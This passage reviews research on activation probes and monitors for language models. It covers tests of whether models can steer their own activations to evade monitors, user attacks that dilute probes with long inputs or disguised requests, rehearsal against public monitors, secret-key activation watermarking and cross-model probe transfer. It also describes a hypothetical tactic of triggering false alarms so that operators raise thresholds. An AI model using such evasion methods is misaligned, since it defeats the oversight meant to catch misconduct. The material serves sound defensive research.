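Researchers tested this by adapting neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which a scanner measures a person's brain activity and a computer converts it to a single signal, such as the size of a circle on a screen. The person tries to make the circle grow without knowing what its size represents.

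In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can change its own activations on request. They showed a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along a chosen direction, such as the one a morality probe uses. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version of the task the model wrote a new sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied the sentence, so that only the activations could change. The activations moved towards the requested label in both versions, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence.

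Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could succeed at this without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are kind and those labelled 0 are cruel, the model only has to write something kind. Aoki and colleagues want evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model uses information about its internal state that an outsider could not reliably work out from the text. A model that correctly reports a high randomness setting after writing a wild sentence does not show privileged access, because another model could guess the setting from the sentence.

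Supplying the sentence does not fully answer the objection, because the model may have been preparing to write a kind sentence when the researchers substituted another, and its activations may still reflect that plan. Lindsey (2026) makes the same point in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and concedes that it partly applies to the paper's own experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. If this explanation is right, the result is less worrying for monitoring, because nobody replaces the reply in normal use. A model that planned a kind sentence would write it, and the monitor's score would be correct.

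Aoki and colleagues then designed a stricter test. They asked four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score that appeared after each turn. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the researchers did not tell the models this. In some sessions a higher probe output earned a higher score, in others a lower output did, and in the rest the scores were random. The sentence and the instruction stayed the same, so a model could infer only from the scores whether to raise or lower the probe's output.

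In 45 of 120 comparisons, the results at the end differed significantly in the right direction, but every effect was small. Half of the comparisons concerned how the models described the sentence, not their activations. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models have no reliable control, which is fair. But chance would produce far fewer than 45 significant results after a correction for multiple testing, so weak control in some models fits the data better than no control. They also note that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks control, although success would be evidence of it.

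### Separating control from skill at writing

Baldelli and colleagues tested the objection by having one model write sentences while another supplied the activations. Five models took turns in both roles. Over 20 turns, the writer saw a score after each sentence and tried to raise it in some sessions and lower it in others. A model with useful access to its own activations should be able to move its own scores further than another equally skilled model can.

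The scores came from 42 different measurements of the activations, which Baldelli and colleagues call readouts. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality and truth. They designed the other 36 to be hard to guess from the text:

- Twelve used random directions within chosen bands of the activations' principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation, then the next most, and so on.
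- Twelve used directions that a separate text-encoding model could not reconstruct from the words.
- Twelve measured how sharply the activations changed course from one token to the next.

They scaled each readout so that a typical sentence scored 50, and 100 points separated the 1st percentile from the 99th.

Readouts also drift as a conversation gets longer. To allow for this, Baldelli and colleagues ran control sessions with the same instructions but random scores, and calculated

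effect = average readout with real scores − average readout with random scores

They then measured control by

control = effect when asked to raise the score − effect when asked to lower it

Any influence of the real scores that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

To predict how well an equally skilled outsider would do, they used the 20 pairs in which the writer and the other model were different. They fitted the formula

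effect in the requested direction ≈ average + writer's skill + other model's susceptibility

and applied it to the five cases in which a model wrote for itself. By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted.

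Aoki and colleagues were right about at least part of the earlier result. A good writer can learn from the scores which sentences work, even when the readouts are obscure. This still matters for monitoring because a real model can choose its words. But the writers were free to change the subject, while a model evading a lie detector would have to find wording that lowered the score and still told the lie.

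### Control with the sentence fixed

A model could change how it processes a sentence no matter who wrote it, so comparing writers cannot reveal the change. Baldelli and colleagues therefore inserted the same sentence as the model's reply in each of 30 turns. They tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 40 sentences and all 42 readouts.

When models were asked for a higher score in some sessions and a lower one in others, Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest gap between the two, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B, and within 0.2 points of zero for seven other models. Explaining how the score worked did not change the gap for the two Qwen models, but Gemma showed a gap only when given the explanation.

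If the scores follow a normal curve, the 100 points between the 1st and 99th percentiles equal about 4.65 standard deviations, so 1.8 points is only 0.08 of a standard deviation. Even if the whole effect lowered the scores of harmful conversations, and those scores varied as much as the scores of ordinary sentences, a monitor would lose at most about 3 percentage points of recall. But these figures are averages over all the readouts, and a model might move some readouts further.

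### No model learned to lower a monitor's score

Baldelli and colleagues next replaced the readouts with monitors for deception, false statements, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. On examples from a different source than their training data, the monitors' AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 and was lowest for deception.

Each of eight models repeated sentences that its monitor already scored fairly high, such as a salesperson's false assurance that a breed of dog was healthy. A model that lowered the score on such a sentence would meet the definition of evasion, since the monitored content would still be there.

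No model learned to change its own activations on request over 20 turns. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, of about one point, and only when it did not know what the monitor detected. That control came from raising the score. With real scores, its readings rose whether it was told to raise or lower them, but they rose more when it was told to raise them.

Three other models' scores moved by up to one point in the wrong direction, mostly when the instructions named the monitored property and suggested how to change the score. This may be because an instruction to ignore deception also introduces the concept. Similarly, Lindsey found that telling a Claude model not to think about a word often left the word more strongly represented than usual.

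Letting the models reason in writing before each reply did not help. The results became much noisier, and no model showed control that lasted over ten turns. Qwen3.5-27B was up to 5 points ahead in the requested direction in turns 2 to 5, but had moved in the wrong direction by turn 7. It did show lasting control over the monitor for false statements when the instructions did not reveal the monitor's purpose, but that was one result among many.

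The monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points within a session, with both real and random scores. This drift was far larger than any change a model produced by following the instructions. A threshold chosen on short conversations could therefore fail in long ones without any evasion.

### A benchmark for control of a named concept

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found much stronger control in a different task, adapted from Lindsey. In this task, a model copies a neutral sentence while following an instruction about an unrelated concept, such as bread. They tested 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 sentences and ten concepts.

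To find the direction for a concept, they took the model's activation when asked about it and subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations lay along this direction while the model copied the sentence. The size of an instruction's effect was

*d′* = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

A forum post about the benchmark, *measuring activation control in llms*, explains that using each model's own variation as the unit should make small and large models comparable.

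The benchmark combines six measures. Five use this kind of unit, and the sixth, which tests intensity, uses a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order.

| Measure | What it tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Strengthening a concept on request | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Pushing a concept below its normal level | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Putting four requested intensities in the right order | 0.35 to 1.00 |
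| Temporal Control | Strengthening a concept in one part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Strengthening it on every type of word | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Strengthening it at one chosen layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

The median model could strengthen a concept by 8.14 standard deviations but push it only 0.21 below normal. Even 0.21 is an overestimate of the models' ability to suppress a concept, because Kowalski and colleagues used the layer with the best result for each model.

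To combine the measures, they converted each result *s* to a value

*p* = ½ + ½(*s*/*D*)

where *D* is the result that counts as full control. For example, *D* is 16.4 for strengthening a concept and 3 for suppressing it. For Dial Rank, *D* is 1. The overall score is

*S* = 2(*p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆*)^(1/6) − 1

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, an *S* of 0.538, calculated from its six values of 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest, 0.059.

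*S* is a poor guide to a model's ability to hide something. A model that could neither suppress a concept nor target a layer would still score 0.59 with full marks on the other four measures. Gemma 4 31B was by far the best at suppression but ranked 21st of 25 overall.

### What the four monitors missed

Kowalski and colleagues also checked whether monitors could detect the concepts from the activations alone. Linear probes with a threshold set for 1% false alarms caught nearly every case in which a model was told to think about a concept, except in the two newest model designs. They caught only 5 to 21% of cases in which a model was told not to think about the concept.

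Three other kinds of monitor gave similar results:

- The Jacobian lens translates activations into a ranked list of words. In nine of 13 models, the concept was among the top ten words in 76 to 99% of cases when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to, the figure was below 10% in 11 of the 13.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It was about as likely to report a suppressed concept as one that nobody had mentioned.
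- A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words. For Gemma 3 27B, it named the concept in 32% of cases when the model was told to think about it, and in none of 500 when the model was told not to.

Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evading the monitors, but it is weak evidence of the kind of evasion that matters for safety. They set the monitors' normal level using sentences copied with no instruction and no mention of the concept. An instruction not to think about bread mostly brought the activations back to this level. A model doesn't need the concept of bread to copy a sentence about an old photograph, so a low score may be correct. To show evasion, they would need evidence that the model was still using the concept when the monitors missed it.

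The probes still detected a trace of the suppressed concept in 5 to 21% of cases, compared with the 1% expected by chance. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, activations pointed towards the suppressed concept slightly more than normal, but they were also shorter, which brought the reading back near its usual level. A monitor that measures only the angle might therefore catch more of these cases. Kowalski and colleagues used standard monitors not trained to resist evasion, and they tested ordinary concepts, which may be easier for a model to control than deception.

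### Different baselines

The studies seem to disagree mainly because they asked for different things and compared the results with different baselines.

| Study | Text being copied or written | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and colleagues | A new or supplied sentence | The same examples, with the opposite label requested | Control, but much weaker with supplied text |
| Aoki and colleagues | One repeated sentence | The same instruction, with scores rewarding the opposite change | Small effects in 45 of 120 comparisons |
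| Baldelli and colleagues, monitor test | One repeated sentence that the monitor flags | The same instruction, with random scores | No model learned to lower the score |
| Kowalski and colleagues | A neutral sentence | No instruction or mention of the concept | Suppressed concepts returned to about their normal level |

In Baldelli and colleagues' monitor test, the sentence contained what the monitor was meant to detect, so to evade it a model had to lower the monitor's score below the level the sentence would normally produce. This task is closest to the benchmark's suppression test, in which most models had little or no effect. In both studies, then, models were much better at strengthening a concept than at weakening one that the text itself brings up.

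Baldelli and colleagues found that models did not learn from the scores how to evade a monitor, but this leaves open whether an instruction alone could help them do so. The real and control sessions used the same instruction, so the measure cancels any effect of the instruction itself. If a model lowered its score as soon as it was asked to, the score would fall in both kinds of session and the measure would not detect the change. Kowalski and colleagues did measure the immediate effect of an instruction, but not on sentences that a safety monitor would flag.

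A better test would have a model repeat a flagged lie with and without an instruction to lower the monitor's score. Researchers could already answer part of the question by comparing Baldelli and colleagues' random-score sessions that asked for a low score with those that asked for a high one.

A model that can raise its monitor score could also set off many false alarms on harmless text. This might lead an operator to raise the threshold, which would make later misconduct easier to miss. None of these studies tested this strategy, which would require the model to plan over many conversations.

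### Larger models

The evidence on model size is mixed. Ji-An and colleagues found that control generally increased with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In Baldelli and colleagues' tests, the three models that showed control with a fixed sentence had 27 to 31 billion parameters, while smaller models from the same families showed none. But Qwen3-32B, an older model of about the same size, also showed none.

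Kowalski and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its score, and newer models often scored lower than older ones in the same family. Lindsey found that earlier or less capable Claude models typically showed a larger difference in how strongly they represented a word between when they were told to think about it and when they were told not to. Newer models don't necessarily have less control, though. In the older Claude models, the word was still strongly represented in the final layer, as if the model were about to write it. In newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded by the final layer, so it affected the activations without affecting the reply.

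Scores on the benchmark don't predict whether a model can learn from feedback. Qwen 3.5 9B had the third-highest overall score but showed no control in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test. Qwen 3.6 27B, which showed control in that test, ranked 23rd on the benchmark. A developer would need to test a new model for both abilities.

Control can also develop during ordinary training. Kowalski and colleagues measured two Olmo models at several stages and found that *S* rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage was meant to teach control. Models also seem able to control their activations while doing another task. Gemma 3 27B could strengthen a requested concept while factoring polynomials, even when the problems were so hard that it solved few of them, although the effect was uncertain on the hardest. Its accuracy was the same with and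 without the instruction.

### Longer feedback

More feedback could help a model find directions it cannot guess. Ji-An and colleagues found that control increased with the number of labelled examples. In Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test, the effect appeared within a few turns and persisted in the two Qwen models, but emerged in Gemma only near the end of 30 turns. Aoki and colleagues found no consistent control over 50 turns. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that showing unmodified models a monitor's past verdicts left its detection rate mostly unchanged, although the models' activations shifted slightly along the direction the monitor uses.

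Simple geometry suggests why short sessions may not be enough. Suppose a model could shift its activations in any direction it chose and see exactly how each shift changed the score. After trying *n* random directions out of *d*, the best direction it could infer would typically have a cosine with the monitor's weights of

cosine ≈ √(*n*/*d*)

With 4,096 directions, a direction inferred from 30 scores would have a cosine of only 0.09 with the probe's weights, but 1,000 scores would raise it to 0.49. In the earlier simple model, a shift of 1.27 directly against the weights of a probe fitted to 100 examples brought a typical harmful conversation down to the threshold. Using the inferred direction, the shift would have to be about 15 with 30 scores and about 2.6 with 1,000. Real models have far less control over their activations than this assumes, and their scores are noisy, but an agent that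 works for days could receive much more feedback than these experiments provided.

A small sample probably gives a model less of an advantage here than during training. Much of the weight of a probe fitted to few examples lies in directions that match the labels only by chance, and a model that knows only that the probe detects deception can't guess them. Ji-An and colleagues also found that models had more control over directions that have a clear meaning, or along which activations vary a lot, than over obscure ones. But none of these studies varied the number of examples used to fit a monitor, so this remains a prediction.

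If this control does grow, monitoring earlier layers may offer some protection. Ji-An and colleagues found almost no control in early layers when they supplied the sentence. In Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test, readouts a third of the way through the network barely moved, and most of the effect appeared two thirds of the way through. Kowalski and colleagues also found the strongest control in the later half of the network, and suggest placing monitors outside that range. A developer who does this has to check that the earlier layer contains the signal, since the model may not compute whether its next statement is true until a later layer.

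## User inputs that avoid detection, and monitors with a secret key

A user can't change a model's weights, but can choose its input text, try many times, and study any monitor that is public. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that probes and detectors of unusual activations could both be deliberately evaded, although on one complex task, writing database queries, evading them made the model perform worse. A monitor's protection therefore depends on what users know about it and how hard they try to evade it.

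### Long inputs

A probe can miss even an undisguised harmful request if the input is long enough. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on inputs that combined a harmful request with a very large amount of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of these requests.

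A short harmful request in a long input barely changes a probe's average score. For example, if a probe gives each of 100 harmful tokens a score of 5 and each of 99,900 harmless tokens a score of −1, the average is −0.994, compared with −1 without the harmful tokens. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average. MultiMax, a version by Kramár and colleagues, scores every token in several ways, takes the highest token score for each way, and adds those scores together. This stops harmless text from diluting the signal, but it also gives a long input many chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, an input of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such score.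 One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The design they chose for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

score = max over *t* of ( Σ *αⱼvⱼ* / Σ *αⱼ* )

Here *vⱼ* is the score of token *j*, *αⱼ* is the weight the probe gives it, and each sum covers the ten tokens ending at *t*. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

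Training an attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at one similar to MultiMax. This is encouraging for developers with few examples, because a better way of combining token scores made up for the lack of long inputs in the training sample.

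### Disguised requests

The improvement didn't extend to disguised requests. For this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to make them harder to recognise, and Kramár and colleagues checked that the replies were still harmful.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
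| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Best-of-ten-token-averages probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The probe that handled long inputs so well missed 42.5% of disguised requests, hardly better than the simplest probe. The linear probe with a moving average missed far fewer, but mainly because it flagged so much, including 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

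Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive red teaming, but it was fairly mild because Gemini rewrote each request only once, without learning whether the rewrite had worked. An earlier version gave feedback over several attempts but was not significantly more effective. A patient human expert might do better than either.

Classifying every prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash would be expensive, so Kramár and colleagues paired it with the probe. The probe alone classifies prompts that it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the pair made fewer errors overall than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

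The pairing helps only if the probe is unsure. A disguised request that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches Flash.

### Tests with attacks aimed at other monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gave an early warning about this weakness. They were looking for cheap ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and trained their monitors on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written. Their best cheap probe scores each token and keeps a running average:

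*Eₜ* = ½*sₜ* + ½*Eₜ₋₁*

where *sₜ* is the latest token's score. The highest value of *E* is the score for the whole prompt. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model, while a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier they tried.

They also put cheap monitors in front of a full-size classifier. The cost of such a pair is

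total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the full-size classifier and passes on 5% of prompts, the pair costs 5.1% as much as running the classifier on everything. In their tests, the best pairs cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

But none of the attacks in these tests targeted the probes. Some came from people trying to get past other classifiers, which protected different models, and the rest were made by automatically changing a fixed set of dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues say that their monitors might do worse under direct attack, and that probes might be affected most because they are part of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

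By contrast, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), a workshop paper, reports that its activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, however much access the attacker had. One explanation, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is that a user can trick a model into a harmful reply much more easily than control its internal states. This is plausible for a user who sees only the replies, but Bailey and colleagues' results show that controlling the internal states is possible. Text classifiers also break easily, so monitors can be more robust than they are and still be easy to evade.

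The papers agree more closely that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* found that their errors were uncorrelated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

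### Human attacks on a production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* did test a probe against people who were trying to defeat the system it belonged to. The probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during each conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For those conversations the final score is

*z* = 0.55*z*_probe + 0.45*z*_classifier

where each *z* is a score before the sigmoid function. If a disguised request gets −1 from the classifier but 2 from the probe, the total is 0.65, so fooling only the text classifier may not be enough. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

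In a bounty programme, participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. One method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nobody found a method that did this for all eight.

This is the best evidence that a system with a probe can resist determined people, but it doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust. An earlier system used two text classifiers and no probe, and participants found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the version with the probe needs about an eighth as much.

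A bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. Participants found no method that got the earlier system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These results came from a probe with a very large training set, so they are weak evidence about one fitted to a hundred examples.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic gave those safeguards a larger "safety margin" than earlier models had, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate security work. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to report methods that get past the safeguards. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cybersecurity safeguards of the later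 Claude Opus 5 begin with a probe that screens all traffic.

### Rehearsing against a public monitor

A fixed monitor always gives the same conversation the same score. If the monitor is public, anyone can run their own copy, test as many prompts as they like, and send the operator only one that has already passed. The operator never sees the failed attempts, so it can't learn from them or suspend the account behind them.

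Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that this applies to the most widely used text classifiers, which anyone can download. Keeping a probe's weights private may not help much if the language model is public. The probe's direction comes from the model, so an attacker can find a similar direction by training another probe on it.

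Their tests support this. An ordinary probe missed 75% of the harmful replies when the prompts were selected without consulting any monitor, and 93% when they were selected using a second, independently trained probe. A probe fitted to very few examples would be harder to copy, since much of its direction is due to chance, but it also has a smaller margin.

Aremu and colleagues apply the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows exactly how it works, as long as the key is secret. A monitor's verdicts must therefore depend on something that users can't guess or work out from the public model. Users can still test inputs against a monitor of the same design with their own key, but evading it doesn't tell them whether they will evade the real one.

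### How activation watermarking works

An ordinary probe uses a direction that already separates harmful from harmless replies. Activation watermarking instead picks a direction at random and trains the model to use it. The secret key determines this direction, *w*, which is a list of random numbers as long as an activation. Before training, *w* is almost unrelated to harm, because a random direction has a cosine close to zero with any direction the model already uses.

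The operator then fine-tunes the model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless replies. For each token, the method measures the cosine of the angle between the activation and the secret direction:

*cₜ* = *hₜ·w* / (|*hₜ*| |*w*|)

The loss for that token is

- *KLₜ* − *λrₜcₜ* in a harmful reply
- *KLₜ* + *λrₜcₜ* in a harmless one

Minimising the loss turns activations towards *w* in harmful replies and away from it in harmless ones. As in reinforcement learning, the *KLₜ* term keeps the model close to the original, so the replies change little. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the watermark.

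In harmful replies, training applies this loss only to tokens from the point where another classifier finds that the harm begins. The weight *rₜ* rises from 0 to 1 over those tokens, because harmful replies usually become more explicit as they go on.

To check a new reply, the monitor takes a weighted average of the cosines, again giving later tokens more weight. Suppose a reply has four tokens with cosines of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the score is 0.675/2.5, or 0.27, compared with a plain average of 0.20. As with any other monitor, the operator sets the threshold on separate harmless examples, but each key needs its own threshold.

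Aremu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in about four hours on one graphics processor. Once the model is in use, the check adds almost no computation. Changes in the model's scores on seven standard tests ranged from a gain of 0.1 percentage points to a loss of 2.2 points, in programming.

### How much the secret key helps

In the main test, attackers knew everything about the monitor except its key. They could question the protected model as often as they liked, but never learned whether it had raised an alarm. They selected prompts that produced harmful replies and evaded a substitute monitor, and Aremu and colleagues then tried these prompts on the real one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the results were:

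| Monitor | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a text classifier | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 37% |

The fairest comparison for the watermark is with the ordinary probe, which used the same training data and layers. The difference matters most to someone who needs several harmful answers. If each reply had an independent chance of evading the monitor, five replies would all evade the ordinary probe 70% of the time (0.93⁵), but the watermark only 0.7% of the time (0.37⁵).

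The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Rehearsing against several keys didn't seem to help. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, only 16 evaded four monitors with different keys, and six of those 16 (37.5%) evaded a fifth monitor, about the same rate as after rehearsing against one key.

Aremu and colleagues believe that the remaining evasion comes from replies that produce a weak watermark under any key. If so, prompts that had passed four monitors should have been unusually likely to pass the fifth, and they weren't. But with only 16 prompts, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%, so the explanation may still be right.

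When attackers used the same search method without rehearsing against any monitor, 68% of harmful replies evaded the watermark, compared with 37% when they rehearsed against the wrong key. Rehearsing against the wrong key shouldn't nearly halve an attacker's success, even if it doesn't help. The two tests probably used prompts or replies that differed in other ways, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much keeping the key secret helps.

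The monitor also missed many harmful replies in attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Across four kinds of such attack, it missed between 34% and 68% of harmful replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though its AUROC was at least 0.90 on all four. It still had the lowest miss rate on three of them.

The watermark also worked against prompts that attackers had prepared on a different model, Mistral-7B, with a different key. With no monitor, between 12% and 32% of these prompts produced a harmful reply from Qwen. With the watermark, at most 5% of the prompts from three kinds of attack produced a harmful reply and escaped detection, but 13% of those from the fourth kind did.

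### Several secret directions in one model

Random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so an operator can give each rule its own direction and see which direction a reply matches best. Aremu and colleagues tested this by training the model to remember a secret for each of 20 invented people. When a reply revealed a secret, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

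They also report that the method detected 80% of disclosures at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it amounts to about one false alarm in the 11,900 examples they used to measure it. Invented secrets are easier to define than harmful advice, so the method may be less accurate for ordinary safety rules.

### Keeping the key secret

The protection depends on users never learning the monitor's verdicts, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor. An operator that blocks every flagged reply reveals those verdicts, since each refusal or answer is a clue to where the threshold lies. A silent monitor avoids this but lets the harmful reply through, leaving the operator to investigate or suspend the account afterwards. This approach suits cases where a user has to ask many questions to do damage, and is much less useful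 if one answer is enough.

The operator also has to keep the fine-tuned model's weights private. Training builds the secret direction into them, so someone who obtained them could look for it by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless replies. The method therefore suits a company that runs a public model on its own servers, but not one that releases the watermarked model for download. If the key leaks, the operator has to fine-tune the model again with a new key, and any other models that share the leaked key are exposed too.

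A secret key doesn't remove the need for good labels either. The model learns what to watermark as harmful from training examples, and Aremu and colleagues relied on another classifier to label where the harm began. If the examples leave out some kind of harm, the model may not learn to watermark it, and a user could get past the monitor without knowing anything about the key.

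## How one monitor is made to work on several models

A cross-model monitor saves a developer from labelling new examples for every model, but it can't be an ordinary probe copied from one model to another.

### Why copying a probe fails

Activations have 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe fitted to one can't be applied directly to the other. Models also differ in depth, and a probe for layer 20 of a 32-layer model has no obvious corresponding layer in a 28-layer model.

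Even models of the same size can't share a probe directly. Bakker and Louizos copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and tested them on multiple-choice trivia questions. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they came from. Results on individual tasks ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. One would expect this spread if the copied weights pointed in an arbitrary direction in the new model, since some arbitrary directions happen to rank texts better than chance and others worse.

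### Distances to shared anchors

With anchors, the average for the same two models rose to 0.940. The idea resembles locating a house by its distance from a church, a station and a bridge, which works on any map, whatever grid the map uses. Bakker and Louizos proceed as follows:

1. They pick the anchors at random from the training prompts, 300 for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.
2. They run each anchor through a model, take the activation of its last token at every layer, and join these activations end to end. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives one vector *g* with 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
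3. For any other text *x*, they calculate the angle between its vector and that of each anchor *aᵢ*:

   *θᵢ* = arccos( *g*(*x*)·*g*(*aᵢ*) / (|*g*(*x*)| |*g*(*aᵢ*)|) )

4. They fit a linear probe to these angles, using labelled examples from one model, and freeze it.
5. To use the probe on another model, they run the same anchors through that model once, without labels, and calculate the angles there.

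Each text becomes a list of 300 or 600 angles in the same order, however wide or deep the model is. Joining the layers also avoids having to choose one. Using labelled data from the source models to choose a single best layer did not consistently work better. The method doesn't rescale the layers before computing the angles, so layers with larger activations have more influence.

In a small example, the three anchors are a request for malware, a question about network security, and a poem. Model A has two numbers per activation and model B has three.

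| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, malware | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Anchor 2, security | (0, 1) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Anchor 3, poem | (−1, 0) | (0, 0, −5) |
| New text | (1.73, 1) | (2, 0, 3.46) |

The activations look quite different, but in both models the new text lies at 30°, 60° and 150° from the three anchors, or 0.524, 1.047 and 2.618 in radians. Suppose a probe fitted on model A is

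score = sigmoid(−2*θ₁* + *θ₂* + *θ₃* − 1.5)

The total is 1.12 and the score is 0.75 on both models. In real models, the angles match less closely. If the angles in model B were 35°, 62° and 148°, the same probe would give a score of 0.72.

### How much accuracy carries over

Bakker and Louizos tested the method on four tasks. In two, the model answered trivia questions, and a probe predicted the option the model would choose in one task and the correct option in the other. In the third, a probe detected replies that another model, Llama Guard, had labelled unsafe. In the fourth, a probe read the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the final answer would be right.

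For each target model, they took the probe from whichever other model had transferred best among the remaining labelled models. They then compared it with an anchored probe fitted on the target itself:

share kept = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of target's own probe − 0.5)

| Task | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, trivia | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
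| Correct option, trivia | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe replies | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Correct solution, mathematics | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

A developer who has labels for only one model can't choose between source probes in this way. Without that choice, the average AUROC fell to about 0.81 for unsafe replies and 0.75 for mathematics.

Describing texts by angles did not reduce performance much by itself. On unsafe replies, the anchored probes were at most 1.6 percentage points of AUROC below ordinary probes on the same model. In mathematics they were 3.9 points better, so the transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe fitted to 2,000 labelled solutions from the target. But the ordinary probe used only one layer, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

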